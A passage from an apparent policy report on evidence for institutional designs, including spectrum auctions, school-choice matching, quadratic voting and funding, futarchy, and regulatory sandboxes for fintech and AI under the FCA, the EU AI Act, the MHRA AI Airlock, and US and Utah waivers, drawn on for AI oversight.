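Australia made a different mistake when it auctioned satellite television licences without asking for deposits. Bidders therefore put in several bids each and then withdrew the high ones. According to McAfee's figures, the price of one licence fell from A$212 million to A$117 million and that of another from A$177 million to A$77 million.

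The American designers could learn from both countries. Congress authorised auctions in August 1993 and gave the FCC about a year to hold the first. The commission chose a format that Milgrom, Robert Wilson and Preston McAfee had proposed, in which all the licences are on sale at once over many rounds. After each round, everyone sees the highest bid on each licence, and a firm that has been outbid can switch to a cheaper one. Firms that hold back in early rounds lose the right to bid on more licences later. A bidder who withdraws must pay the difference if the licence sells for less, which closes the Australian loophole. Before the first sale in 1994, Charles Plott's laboratory at Caltech tested versions of the rules on paid volunteers.

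Laboratory experiments had already shown that bidders often depart from the detailed predictions of auction theory, though Milgrom reports that several of the main tendencies it predicts held up. Under the new format, licences that are close substitutes were expected to sell for similar prices, which was easy to check. They did, whereas under most older designs they had not. Milgrom helped to write the rules, so he is not a neutral judge, but the prices are public and others can check them.

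Live use then showed that bidders could send each other messages through their bids. In a sale of 1996 and 1997, a phone company ended some of its bids with the number of a licence it wanted, to warn a rival away from it. The FCC later made bidders pick from preset amounts. The commission has since numbered its auctions past 100, and the one that closed in March 2017 raised $19.8 billion, according to CEPA's *Spectrum auction note*.

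No government ever tested spectrum auctions against a randomised comparison group. People trust them because each sale produces public figures within weeks or months, and because designers have corrected the rules many times after seeing what bidders did. Feedback on AI verifiers will be slower, since it may take years to find out that a model they passed was dangerous.

### Matching pupils to schools

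Cities that let parents choose a state school need a rule for schools with too many applicants. Until 2005, Boston first gave each school's places to pupils who had listed it as their first choice, in order of priority (based on having a sibling there, for example), and then moved on to second choices. Places were final once given.

Suppose three schools, A, B and C, have one place each. Maya and Omar both like A best, then B, then C. Lena prefers B, then A, then C. School A gives Omar the highest priority, then Maya, then Lena. School B gives Maya the highest priority, then Lena, then Omar. Under the old Boston rule, A takes Omar and B takes Lena in the first round. Maya asks for B in the second round, but it is full, so she ends up at C even though she had the highest priority at B. She would have got into B by falsely ranking it first.

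Deferred acceptance, which the mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962, changes one thing: schools hold places provisionally until the end.

1. Omar and Maya apply to A, which holds Omar and rejects Maya. Lena applies to B, which holds her.
2. Maya applies to B, which prefers her to Lena, holds Maya and rejects Lena.
3. Lena applies to A, which keeps Omar and rejects her.
4. Lena applies to C, which takes her. Nobody is left to apply, so all the places become final.

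Maya loses nothing by listing A first, and no pupil can do better under this rule than by giving an honest list. But Lena is worse off than before, and a city that makes this change should expect some families to notice such losses.

Several studies supported the change. *School choice* (Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez, 2003) found serious flaws in the rules used by Boston and three other American cities. Yan Chen and Tayfun Sönmez then ran a laboratory experiment. In the version designed to resemble a real city, about seven in ten volunteers listed schools honestly under deferred acceptance, compared with about one in seven under the Boston rule. *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues, 2006) found in Boston's records that some parents also listed schools strategically, taking into account how many places each school had. Others didn't, and many of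 their children went unassigned when a different list would have got them into a school they wanted. About 80% of pupils got their stated first choice, but this overstated the system's success because many parents had put first a school they thought they could get.

The Boston School Committee voted to adopt deferred acceptance in July 2005. A critical argument was that the old rule was unfair to parents who didn't rank schools strategically. England banned its version of the old rule in 2007 over the same concern.

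Each high school programme in New York City used to make its own offers, so some pupils held several while others had none, and around 30,000 a year ended up at schools they had not listed. The city introduced a single match based on deferred acceptance for pupils starting in 2004, and that figure fell to about 3,000 in the first year. *The Welfare Effects of Coordinated Assignment* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Agarwal and Pathak, 2017) estimated that most of the gain came from coordinating the offers, and that further changes to the algorithm would matter much less. As with the Gujarat package, a reform's success may not be due to its most elegant part.

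There was also earlier evidence on deferred acceptance from matching doctors to hospitals. In the 1960s, several British regions began matching new doctors to hospital posts under different rules. Alvin Roth, who later redesigned the American doctors' match and advised both New York and Boston, studied which systems lasted. Edinburgh and Cardiff kept their rules, which were stable, meaning that no doctor and hospital would both have preferred each other to their assigned matches. Newcastle, Birmingham and Sheffield used unstable rules and eventually abandoned them, as people made private deals beforehand, although two small schemes with unstable rules survived. John Kagel and Roth then compared the Newcastle and Edinburgh rules in a laboratory, with all else equal, and the stable rules again did better at stopping early deals.

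*Resolving Conflicting Preferences in School Choice* (2009) criticises deferred acceptance, arguing that the old Boston rule lets families show how strongly they want a school. If two children both prefer school A, one slightly and the other strongly, deferred acceptance may decide between them by lottery. Under the Boston rule, the second child's family can risk ranking A first while the other family ranks a safer school first. New York's match also capped lists at twelve programmes, so a pupil who wanted more than twelve popular ones still had to choose tactically which to list.

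People do not always report their preferences honestly, even when honesty is provably their best strategy. In *The Limits of Incentives in Economic Matching Procedures*, Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer studied applicants to Israeli graduate programmes in psychology, some of which offered the same place with or without a scholarship. The scholarship came with no conditions, yet nearly a fifth of applicants ranked the unfunded place higher or left the funded one off their list. Weaker applicants were more likely to do so. Many of them would never have won the scholarship, so the mistake often made no difference, but designers cannot assume that people will understand a good rule without explanation.

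### Quadratic voting

In an ordinary vote, a person who cares a little counts as much as one who cares a lot. Quadratic voting gives everyone a budget of tokens and charges the square of the number of votes, so one vote on an issue costs 1 token, two cost 4 and five cost 25. With 25 tokens, a voter could cast five votes on one issue, or four on one and three on another. Each extra vote costs more than the last (1, 3, 5, 7 and so on), so voters who stop buying when the next vote isn't worth its tokens end up with votes roughly in proportion to how much the issue matters to them.

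The best-known political use of quadratic voting was in the Colorado House in 2019. Democrats had about $40 million to spend on more than 100 bills, which would have cost over $120 million in total. The Colorado Sun (2019) reported that Representative Chris Hansen had tried giving each member 15 ordinary votes the year before and got a "big blob" of bills with similar totals. Quadratic voting produced a clearer order, led by a bill on equal pay for women.

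It is hard to say what difference the new voting rule made, because party leaders still had a large role in deciding which bills got money, and some bills with few votes were funded anyway. Hansen thought that many of the bills would have won under any procedure. Senate Democrats ranked their favourites instead, which the senator in charge preferred as more straightforward. The only evaluation came from the organisers and a newspaper. A better test would have taken little effort, since the same members could have voted on the same list under both procedures.

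Quadratic voting depends on voters being separate people. With 100 tokens, one person can buy 10 votes on an issue, but someone who splits them among 100 fake identities can buy 100. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack. It is hardly a danger in a legislature, but online organisations often can't tell who is behind an account. *Concave is the New Linear* (2026) replayed past votes at five of them as if they had used quadratic voting. At Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange governed by the holders of its token, an attacker would have needed about $75,000, roughly 4,000 times less than under one vote per token.

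Real people can also collude. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) shows that two voters who favour different projects both gain by trading support. A voter who spends 100 tokens on one project gives it 10 votes. If both voters instead split their 100 tokens evenly between the two projects, each project gets about 14. Legislators routinely trade favours, and anonymous voting like Colorado's makes such deals harder, but not impossible, to enforce.

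### Quadratic funding

A sponsor can use the same idea to share out grants. It tops up donations so that each project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its individual donations. A project with one donor who gives $100 receives $100, while a project with 100 donors who give $1 each receives 100 squared, or $10,000, of which $9,900 is subsidy. In practice the sponsor scales all the subsidies down to fit a fixed pool.

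*A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (2018), which introduced the rule, already described fraud and collusion as its central weaknesses. *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (2020) gives the example of two project owners who back each other. If each puts $100 into their own project, neither gets a subsidy, but if each gives $50 to both projects, each project gets $200, double what its owner spent, as long as the matching pool is large enough.

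Gitcoin, a platform that funds open-source software, has the longest record. Its first round, in February 2019, had 200 donors and a subsidy pool of $25,000. *gtc retrospective*, by Gitcoin's founder Owocki (2026), reports that the platform had channelled $72 million to projects by the fifteenth round. Fraud also grew. In round 14, Gitcoin's systems flagged 16,073 of 44,886 contributors as fake or duplicate accounts and stopped them from influencing the subsidies. The team estimated that those accounts would otherwise have affected about a quarter of the funds.

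Gitcoin's *GR14 Governance Brief* gives an unusually frank account of how well the checks worked. Human reviewers examined a sample of accounts, as the back-checkers in Gujarat did, and from that sample the team estimated that only about 9,900 accounts were fake, and at most about 11,200. At least 4,800 real people had probably lost their say. The team partly blamed a cut in human reviews from 12,000 in the previous round to 3,000, which had saved $10,000 to $15,000.

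Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025) proved in *Fair Decisions through Plurality* that even with honest donors, the rule overfunds projects whenever they care about one another's benefit, because the original proof assumed that everyone was selfish. Six of the eight volunteer managers they interviewed said it over-rewarded popular projects. Their replacement gives more weight to support that comes from different social groups. The first version had better mathematical properties but failed in practice. Of 38 rounds since late 2023, 32 used the second version, either alone or blended with the old rule.

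All eight managers thought the new rule distributed money better, though half worried that it would discourage people from taking part. Miller and colleagues designed the rule they evaluated, and Weyl also helped invent the old one. Their evidence consists of adoption, opinions and simulations, and nobody has shown whether the money did more good under the new rule. Few sponsors may now remain to test this. Owocki wrote in July 2026 that the market for such funding was "on life support" because investors had moved to AI.

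### Decisions by prediction market

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a system called futarchy, in which people vote on goals and use betting markets to choose the means. For each proposal, traders bet on a measure of success in two markets, one for if the proposal passes and one for if it fails. If market prices imply a score of 108 with the proposal and 100 without it, the proposal passes, and organisers cancel all bets in the market for its failure.

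In 2025, Optimism, a network for cryptocurrency transactions, ran one of the few trials with a comparison. A market and the network's usual grants council each chose five projects from the same 22. Optimism announced the question and design beforehand, and measured growth in the money deposited with each project on its networks over 84 days. Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* reports that 430 forecasters took part, after 4,122 suspected bots were removed, and that deposits in the market's choices grew by about $32.5 million more than deposits in the council's.

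That result is weaker than it looks because the two lists shared two projects, leaving only three on each side to compare. Most of the difference came from one of the market's picks, which the council had ranked sixth, one point short of its top five. The market also picked the worst performer of all. Forecasters expected the market's five choices to gain about $239 million, but the projects gained about $31 million. The forecasts may have been so far off because traders used play money and lost nothing by being wrong. Afterward, one council participant said the council made a poor comparison group because it had received little more than a list of names, and suggested comparing the market with a random draw instead. Optimism answered that the council had been free to run its usual process. Optimism's follow-up, *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis*, found that the projects' earlier growth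 seemed to explain what had looked like an effect of the grants.

Some other evidence is weaker still. Weidener and Shilina's *Futarchy in decentralized science* found that past decisions by a group funding longevity research always matched what futarchy would have chosen. But they ran no markets and, as they disclosed, estimated the value of each option themselves, already knowing what had happened. Google, Microsoft and the CIA have tried internal prediction markets, but Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* (2026) notes that all these trials were small and only some went well.

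Futarchy's logic also has a flaw. Its markets measure how things turn out when proposals pass, which is subject to selection bias, but a good decision depends on what passing would cause. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* gives the example of a $600,000 advertising campaign with a 20% chance of including a prime slot. The campaign is worth $1.2 million with the slot and $100,000 without it, so on average it loses $280,000. But traders expect the campaign to pass mainly if the slot comes through, so they price the "pass" market as if it will, and that high price can get the campaign approved. One remedy is to settle some decisions at random, which means sometimes adopting proposals that the market rates as bad.

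Organisations that use these markets have kept people in charge to varying degrees. Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana* counted at least a dozen teams with proposals on MetaDAO, a platform where markets make the decisions, though Blockworks reports elsewhere that any three of six designated key holders can cancel a proposal. GnosisDAO, another cryptocurrency organisation, has approved a nine-month pilot, apparently in 2026. The pilot was proposed by kas.eth in *GIP-145* and would show market estimates to voters but leave the decision to them. This is a safer way to start, and a record of estimates beside votes would be useful, but it won't show what would have happened if the rejected proposals had been adopted.

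The best result for a decision market comes from choosing which studies to repeat. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister and colleagues (2024) had 162 social scientists trade on whether 41 published experiments would hold up when repeated. They then repeated the 12 with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest and two chosen at random. Of the top 12, 83% held up, compared with 33% of the bottom 12. Conditions were ideal for a decision market because each question had a clear answer and choosing a study could not change whether its finding was true.

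### How often laboratory results hold up

Designers of auctions and matching systems relied on laboratory experiments, so the reliability of such experiments matters to anyone following their example. Camerer and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics*, repeated 18 experiments from two leading economics journals. Each repeat had at least a 90% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original, and eleven succeeded. Two later projects, on social science experiments in *Nature* and *Science* and on the online experiments above, had similar results.

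| Project | Experiments repeated | Share that held up | Average effect compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics laboratories, 2016 | 18 | 61% | 66% |
| *Nature* and *Science*, 2018 | 21 | 62% | about 50% |
| Online experiments, 2024 | 26 | 54% | 45% |

With only eighteen experiments, the true replication rate for economics experiments of this kind could lie anywhere from about 36% to 83%. Some of the effects that failed to replicate may also be real but smaller than the original studies suggested. As a rough guide, a rule reported to improve behaviour by 10 points in one laboratory will probably improve it by about five to seven points in another.

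These figures do not measure how well laboratory results carry over to a government programme. A finding can replicate every time among students playing for small sums and still fail to appear among firms with lawyers and millions at stake. Behaviour absent from the laboratory can also appear in the field, as when real bidders found a way to send threats through their bids. Camerer and colleagues also chose ordinary published experiments, most of which did not test a design that someone was about to use.

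Plott's auction tests and the comparison of the Newcastle and Edinburgh rules were meant only to show whether a particular set of rules would break down under simple conditions. Researchers could run similar experiments on AI verification by planting faults in a set of models and paying auditors to look for them, with some auditors chosen by the developer and others assigned at random. If the auditors chosen by developers reported fewer of the faults, a state would have good reason to worry about letting developers pick their verifiers. If the two groups did equally well, the state would still not know what happens when a verifier's largest client threatens to leave.

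## Regulatory sandboxes as a source of evidence

Laboratory tests of AI verifiers would leave out the pressure of real clients and real money. A regulatory sandbox restores some of that pressure, because firms try out new products on actual customers while a regulator watches. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises financial firms in Britain, announced the first sandbox in 2015 for financial technology (fintech) companies. By 2021 there were 73 sandboxes in 57 countries, according to *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022).

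Governments say they run sandboxes mainly to help young firms get good products to market sooner and to help regulators learn how a new technology behaves and which rules need to change. A sandbox could easily do either without the other. Almost all the careful measurement so far concerns the firms, but a government that wants to know how to oversee AI mainly needs the lessons for regulators.

### How a sandbox works

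*Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) describes how the FCA selects firms for its sandbox. Firms apply for one of two rounds a year. An applicant must show that its product is a genuine innovation, that it would benefit British consumers, and that the regulator's help would be useful. It also needs a developed test plan with criteria for judging the result, and safeguards for customers, including a way to compensate them if something goes wrong. The FCA accepted 118 firms in five cohorts between November 2016 and April 2019.

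Each firm then gets a case officer, who helps design the test, explains which rules apply and guides the firm through the licence paperwork. Some regulators also relax rules during the test or promise not to punish certain breaches, while others give only advice. This choice determines what a test can show. Suppose a rule requires a human adviser to approve every loan that an AI system recommends. If the regulator waives the rule, the test can show whether bad loans become more common. If the regulator gives only advice, the test can show what the rule costs the firm and how often the adviser overrules the system.

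During the test, the firm serves a limited number of customers under a restricted licence and reports to the FCA regularly. After six months it submits a final report on the results and its plans, and leaves the sandbox. Firms often then apply for a permanent licence, while others agree with the FCA that they do not need one, or rethink their business.

The FCA publishes the names of the firms it accepts, which gives outside researchers a starting point. The EU's AI Act requires the authorities that run AI sandboxes to write an exit report on each participant and to publish at least a summary of an annual report on results, incidents and lessons. Exit reports become public only if the company and the authority both agree, so the published ones will probably be the more flattering ones.

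### Do firms benefit?

Cornelli and colleagues, most of whom worked at the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, studied whether entering the FCA's sandbox helped fintechs raise money. Firms entered in cohorts, so the researchers could compare those already in with those that would enter later. Every firm in the comparison applied and was accepted, which removes much of the difference between entrants and outsiders. The design resembles the phased introduction of a law described earlier, except that the order of entry was not random.

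A study of 56 firms, using data from 2014 to mid-2019, found that they raised about 15% more capital after entering a sandbox. Their chance of raising any money in a given quarter rose by 3.1 percentage points, about half of the 6.1% average. A comparison of 54 of these firms with 158 similar fintechs that never entered gave almost the same results. *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (2020), a version of the study that the same team revised in 2023, adds that entrants were more likely to survive and obtain patents.

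The two main figures, a 50% rise in how often firms raised money and a 15% rise in how much they raised, are hard to reconcile. If deals had stayed the same size, the total would also have risen by about 50%. A 15% rise would mean that deals had shrunk by about a quarter. The mismatch probably comes from how the researchers measured capital. Firms raise nothing in most quarters, and zero has no logarithm, so the researchers added one to every amount before taking logarithms. The result then depends on the unit. When a firm goes from raising nothing to raising $1 million, the measure rises by 0.7 if the unit is a million dollars and by 13.8 if it is one dollar. Methods that handle zeros better gave similar results, so funding probably did rise, but the 15% figure is a poor guide to how much.

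Hellmann and colleagues matched each sandbox firm with one fast-growing start-up from the same industry and founding year, chosen at random from those available. They followed both for up to three years before and after the sandbox firm's entry. In 46 pairs with usable company accounts, the sandbox firms had 22 employees on average and the matched firms had 11. In 38 pairs with fundraising data, sandbox firms raised money in 17.4% of quarters and the others in 12.8%. But sandbox firms did not improve after entry. They raised money in 19.6% of quarters before it and 16.2% afterwards, a difference that could easily be chance. Hellmann and colleagues concluded that the sandbox mostly attracts and selects stronger firms.

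| | Cornelli and colleagues | Hellmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox firms | 56 | 46 for accounts, 38 for fundraising |
| Comparison | Later entrants, then 158 similar outsiders | One similar outsider for each entrant |
| Period after entry | Up to mid-2019, so short for later cohorts | Up to three years |
| Average chance of raising money in a quarter | 6.1% | 15.1% |
| Change in that chance after entry | Up 3.1 points | Down about 1 point, not significant |

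These results conflict less than they appear to. Cornelli and colleagues found that the effect peaked in the third quarter after entry and disappeared after about two years. Their data end in mid-2019, so the later cohorts contributed only their early quarters, when the effect was strongest. The fundraising sample in the Oxford study covers an average of more than ten quarters per firm after entry. If the sandbox gives firms a temporary boost, averaging over this longer period would dilute it. The fading may also have inflated the estimate from the cohort comparison, because later entrants were compared with early entrants whose advantage was wearing off.

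The Oxford study was also too small to rule out a modest gain. The 95% interval for its estimate of the change after entry runs from a fall of roughly eight points to a rise of six, which easily includes a rise of 3.1 points. If that were the true effect, a study of this size would find a statistically significant rise only about one time in seven. But the interval rules out a 50% increase, which for these firms would have been nearly ten points.

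Hellmann and colleagues suggest another reason. Cornelli and colleagues allowed the effect of entry to vary with a firm's age, location and chief executive's sex. Unless the researchers rescale these measures first, the main estimate in such a model describes a firm that scores zero on all of them, which here would be a brand-new company outside London run by a woman. Younger firms gained most from the sandbox, so an estimate for brand-new ones would be higher than the average.

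Each team studied fewer than half of the firms that had entered the sandbox, mostly because the others had incomplete records. Firms with complete records may well be the more successful ones. Neither team compared entrants with rejected applicants, who would be a better comparison group than firms that never showed any interest, and whose identities the FCA knows. If the FCA ever had more suitable applicants than places, it could choose among them by lottery and publish the outcomes for those admitted and those turned away.

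Cornelli and colleagues found that the effect on funding was strongest in the first two quarters, when most firms would still have been running their tests. They concluded that investors treated admission as a certificate of quality. This matters for AI because a company can gain from being in a sandbox before the test has shown anything about its product, whether or not the product later turns out to be safe.

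The Oxford study's more hopeful finding concerns firms outside the sandbox. After a firm entered, more start-ups appeared in its industry two and three quarters later, and more of them raised money after four quarters. Hellmann and colleagues called this strong evidence, but three of their 18 estimates (two outcomes at nine points in time) were significant at the 10% level or better, and chance alone would produce one or two. The FCA may also have favoured firms from industries that were about to grow.

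Their explanation is plausible, though. Once a regulator has accepted one firm's way of complying with a rule, others can copy it. They give the example of Britain's first regulated equity crowdfunding platform, which lets the public buy small stakes in companies. It agreed with the FCA that investors could certify themselves through short online tutorials and quizzes, and later platforms could expect the same treatment. If sandboxes help an industry this way, the benefit comes from the regulator's answers, and publishing more of them would spread it further.

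### Do regulators learn anything?

The FCA reviewed its own sandbox in 2017 and reported four successes: firms got to market faster, found it easier to raise money, tested more products, and worked with the FCA on safeguards for consumers. Law professor Hilary Allen points out in *Regulatory Sandboxes*, a 2025 review of the first ten years, that only the last of these is mainly about the public. The academic studies also cannot show whether sandboxes improved regulation or left customers better off. Cornelli and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that it was too early to judge the effects on consumers or financial stability.

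Allen also doubts that regulators learn much from firms that volunteer. A sandbox gives regulators no information about companies whose products already comply with the law, or about companies that insist the law does not apply to them. For AI, the second group could be the most important to understand.

Another concern is that an agency has a stake in the success of a company it picks for its sandbox, and hears about the technology mainly from the people selling it. Allen argues that this can turn regulators into advocates who are slow to criticise and reluctant to share what they know with agencies sponsoring rival firms. This is more a prediction about incentives than a measured effect, but it resembles the problem in Gujarat, where auditors reported what their clients wanted until someone other than the client chose and paid them.

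The closest thing to direct evidence is Doug Sarro's study of Canadian securities regulators and cryptocurrency trading platforms, which Allen summarises. Sarro found that regulators kept using sandbox tools to oversee platforms long after the platforms had nominally left the sandbox. The regulators tended to act on a risk only if it resembled one they knew from traditional finance, or after it had done enough harm to attract public attention. A sandbox is supposed to do the opposite. But this is one case in an unusually troubled industry, and there is no way to tell whether the same regulators would have noticed the risks sooner without a sandbox.

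Cooperation between countries has also disappointed. In October 2020 the Global Financial Innovation Network, a group of financial regulators, invited firms to test products in several countries at once. Firms had to meet the entry criteria of every country they chose. Of 38 applicants, nine passed the assessment and two reached live testing, and Allen found no later round. The network had set out to learn whether a cross-border sandbox was workable, and the trial did at least show clearly that most applicants could not pass the assessment.

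Running a sandbox is expensive because each firm needs individual attention. Allen cites a 2019 report for the United Nations by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance and others, which found that almost two thirds of the regulators interviewed had significantly underestimated the resources they would need. The report concluded that regulators could settle most questions raised in sandboxes without a live test. Many regulators already had innovation offices, which advise firms without relaxing any rules and might achieve similar results for less money.

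Wolf-Georg Ringe, another law professor, defended sandboxes in 2023, arguing that legislation is too slow for AI. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before chatbots such as ChatGPT existed, whereas a regulator can adjust a sandbox quickly. Ringe also argued that supervised tests protect consumers by finding dangers early, and that they help regulators and companies to trust each other. Allen worries about that kind of trust. Hester Peirce, a member of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, raised the opposite concern in 2018, warning that regulators who run a sandbox may act as gatekeepers and slow innovation.

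Because firms volunteer for regulatory sandboxes, the results cannot show how common a problem is across an industry, such as how often AI lending tools treat people unfairly. Sandboxes are better suited to finding faults in rules. Selection matters less there, because one honest firm that cannot comply is enough to raise the question of whether a rule is workable, even if the firm is unusual.

Some of Allen's case against AI sandboxes has dated quickly. To show generative AI's limits, Allen cites a model that miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry" and the doubts of Goldman Sachs's head of stock research, who saw few clear uses for the technology in 2024. AI systems have since become far more capable, which weakens the claim that there is little innovation worth encouraging. It does not affect the points about volunteers and advocacy, however, and more capable systems make a regulator's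 mistakes more harmful.

With little extra work, a regulator could check whether a sandbox teaches it anything. Before each test, staff would write down the question they want answered, the answer they expect and how sure they are. Afterwards, they would record what they now believe and what changed their minds. If their answers hardly changed over 20 tests, the sandbox would have been an expensive way to confirm what they already thought. If an innovation office could answer the same questions, the regulator could also compare what it learned from each.

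### AI sandboxes in the European Union

Under the AI Act, companies can use a sandbox to develop, train and test an AI system. They still have to obey the Act, but they are not fined under it if they follow the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith. Each member state originally had until 2 August 2026 to set up a sandbox or join another country's.

Marcelin's *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, cites an August 2025 count by the legal scholar Deirdre Ahern. Of the 27 member states, only Spain had a sandbox in operation, five others were building theirs, and sixteen had not announced any plans. Amendments to the Act came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline for national sandboxes, and postponed it by a year. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on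 artificial intelligence* (2026), every member state must now have a national sandbox running by 2 August 2027. The Commission's AI Office may also run one for the whole EU, with priority for smaller companies.

The amendments moved the duties for many high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The sandboxes and the duties were originally due to start on the same day, but the sandboxes are now due four months before the duties. If a national sandbox opens on its deadline, a company that starts a six-month test that day will finish two months after the duties take effect. Countries can help companies prepare, or learn enough to improve their own guidance in time, only if they open their sandboxes well before the deadline.

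Spain's sandbox opened in 2025 with 12 high-risk systems, and in December the Spanish AI agency, AESIA, published guidelines on complying with the EU AI Act. Marcelin credits the sandbox with making the guidelines possible. They are among the few public signs that a regulator has learned something from an AI sandbox that other companies can use. However, AESIA might have written similar guidelines without the 12 companies. Comparing them with guidance from countries that had no sandbox could help test this, by showing which questions only the Spanish guidelines cover.

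The companies that take part will mostly be small. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft Implementing Regulation* (2025) describes draft rules under which smaller firms would enter free of charge and authorities could recover their costs from larger ones. This is a sensible use of public money, but it means that sandboxes will produce little evidence about the largest AI developers, whose systems most people use.

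The Act's aims for sandboxes include greater legal certainty, shared best practice, innovation, evidence for regulators and faster access to the market, so almost any sandbox could count as a partial success. Failure would be easier to recognise if authorities tested one specific worry. Marcelin warns that authorities will differ in resources and strictness, so companies may pick the most lenient country. To check, the Commission could give staff at several national sandboxes the same description of an AI system, with the same planted faults, and compare their advice. If one authority objected to a fault that another passed, the sandboxes would not be providing legal certainty, and a company's choice of country would matter, as a Gujarat factory's choice of auditor once did.

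On 9 September 2026 the Commission proposed a separate, non-binding Council recommendation to member states on sandboxes in general. It is meant for areas that EU legislation does not yet cover, according to the Commission's press release in Europalov's *Rekommandasjon om felles regler for å støtte europeisk innovasjon* (2026), so the AI Act's sandboxes keep their own rules. Member states agreed on the text within three months. The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026), published on 4 December, reports that it calls for clear entry conditions, an exit strategy and procedures for stopping experiments that fail or could cause harm. The recommendation also encourages governments and the Commission to write joint guidance on evaluating sandboxes.

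Procedures for stopping a harmful experiment require a decision about how much harm justifies stopping, and a non-binding text leaves that decision to each country. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, sees the initiative as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. If governments run sandboxes to find rules they can drop, they may be disappointed by a test that shows a rule is protecting people. That result would be at least as valuable as one that shows a rule is useless, and an honest evaluation would count both.

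In a policy note, CybeRights (2026) argues that AI sandboxes will deliver the benefits expected of them only if authorities deliberately design them for learning. That is probably right, and the design work is fairly routine. Authorities would write down their questions before testing starts, use the same forms in every country and keep the results of unsuccessful tests.

### Britain's AI Airlock

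The AI Airlock, a sandbox for medical devices that use AI, comes closest to that description. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) launched it in 2024 to study how well existing rules work for such devices. Part of the device makers' role is to help the MHRA examine its own rules, so the Airlock emphasizes learning more than the FCA's sandbox did.

The AI Airlock pilot accepted four of 36 applicants, and the second phase accepted seven of 51, according to the Datasphere Initiative's *MHRA* (2026). Under the terms in MHRA's *AI Airlock pilot cohort*, applicants would pay no fee but would have to pay for their own studies and data. Each product would have its own test plan, and testing would take about six months. These terms favour companies that can afford a study that may not lead to a sale.

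MHRA's *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report* covers the period from April 2025 to March 2026. It describes the cases of seven technologies, recommends changes to the rules and includes lessons from an independent evaluation. The technologies included software that writes clinical notes, according to MHRA's *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026). Having an outside evaluation puts the Airlock ahead of most sandboxes. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) had also identified gaps in the rules and made recommendations, so outsiders can now compare two rounds of findings with what the regulator does next.

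A device can perform badly in the Airlock without the sandbox having failed. Poor performance may be the most useful result if the existing rules would have let the device through. The sandbox would fail if a test left MHRA and the company no closer to an answer, or if they could have got the answer elsewhere for less money.

The MHRA can check the second possibility because it also held simulation workshops, where interested parties worked through problems, and published summaries of them. It could state whether each recommendation came from testing a product or from a workshop. If nearly all of them came from workshops, the UN report's conclusion about live tests would hold for medical AI too, and the agency could run many more workshops for the cost of seven product tests.

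Whether MHRA acts on the recommendations is also a fair longer-term test of the sandbox. If it has not acted on any of them in three years, either the lessons were unimportant or the agency could not use them. If it has acted, evaluators would still need to ask whether it would have made the same changes anyway. A dated list of the changes the agency was already planning would make that easier to answer.

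The second-phase evaluation was unlikely to end the programme, whatever it found, because the MHRA had already decided to run a third phase. Before the evaluation report came out, an MHRA press release said that the findings would help to shape the design of phase three.

### Waivers in the United States

American proposals rely more on relaxing rules. Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025. Under the bill as introduced, an AI company could ask the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to waive or modify federal rules that hinder its work. A waiver would last two years, and the office could renew it for a total of up to ten years. Congress would get regular reports on how often agencies had waived or modified rules.

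The number of waivers shows how much companies use the scheme, but not whether it works. Companies may want relief from a rule that serves no purpose or from one that is expensive because it protects people. If 50 companies obtained waivers from the same rule, Congress would know that the rule was unpopular but would still have to find out whether it was needed.

A waiver under such a law should count as a failure if people came to more harm where a company had the waiver than where a similar company followed the rule. Waivers create a comparison group of companies still under the rule, but the companies that ask for waivers will differ from those that do not. The agency responsible for the rule could reduce that problem by choosing at random which requests to grant immediately and which to grant a year later. It would also have to name the harm it was looking for before the first waiver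 began. Ten years is a long time for a test, and Sarro's Canadian platforms show how easily temporary arrangements become the normal way of regulating a company.

A 2024 Utah law lets the state relax its rules for companies testing AI. In a state-approved pilot that began on 5 October 2026, an AI system from Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, an article in Becker's Hospital Review, the system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. Utah already let another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medicines, but a renewal builds on a doctor's diagnosis.

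Supervision loosens in stages. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it takes effect, reviews decisions for patients 101 to 500 afterwards, and then checks a weekly sample. This is a sound way to limit the damage from early mistakes, and the records could show a good deal about the system's accuracy. But each new stage begins after a set number of patients, which measures the system's experience rather than its accuracy. To make each stage a test, the state would need to set an error rate above which supervision does not loosen.

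The numbers also limit what the reviews can detect. The next table gives the chance that doctors would see no serious errors, at three possible error rates.

| True rate of serious errors | No errors in the first 100 patients | No errors in the first 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 61% |
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.7% |
| 3 in 100 | 5% | practically zero |

A record with no errors would rule out only error rates above about 3% after 100 patients, and above about 0.6% after 500. This is probably good enough for mild acne treatments, since a wrong cream rarely does lasting damage. Thresholds of 100 and 500 patients would be far too low for medicines that can kill one patient in a thousand, so other states should not copy them for riskier drugs.

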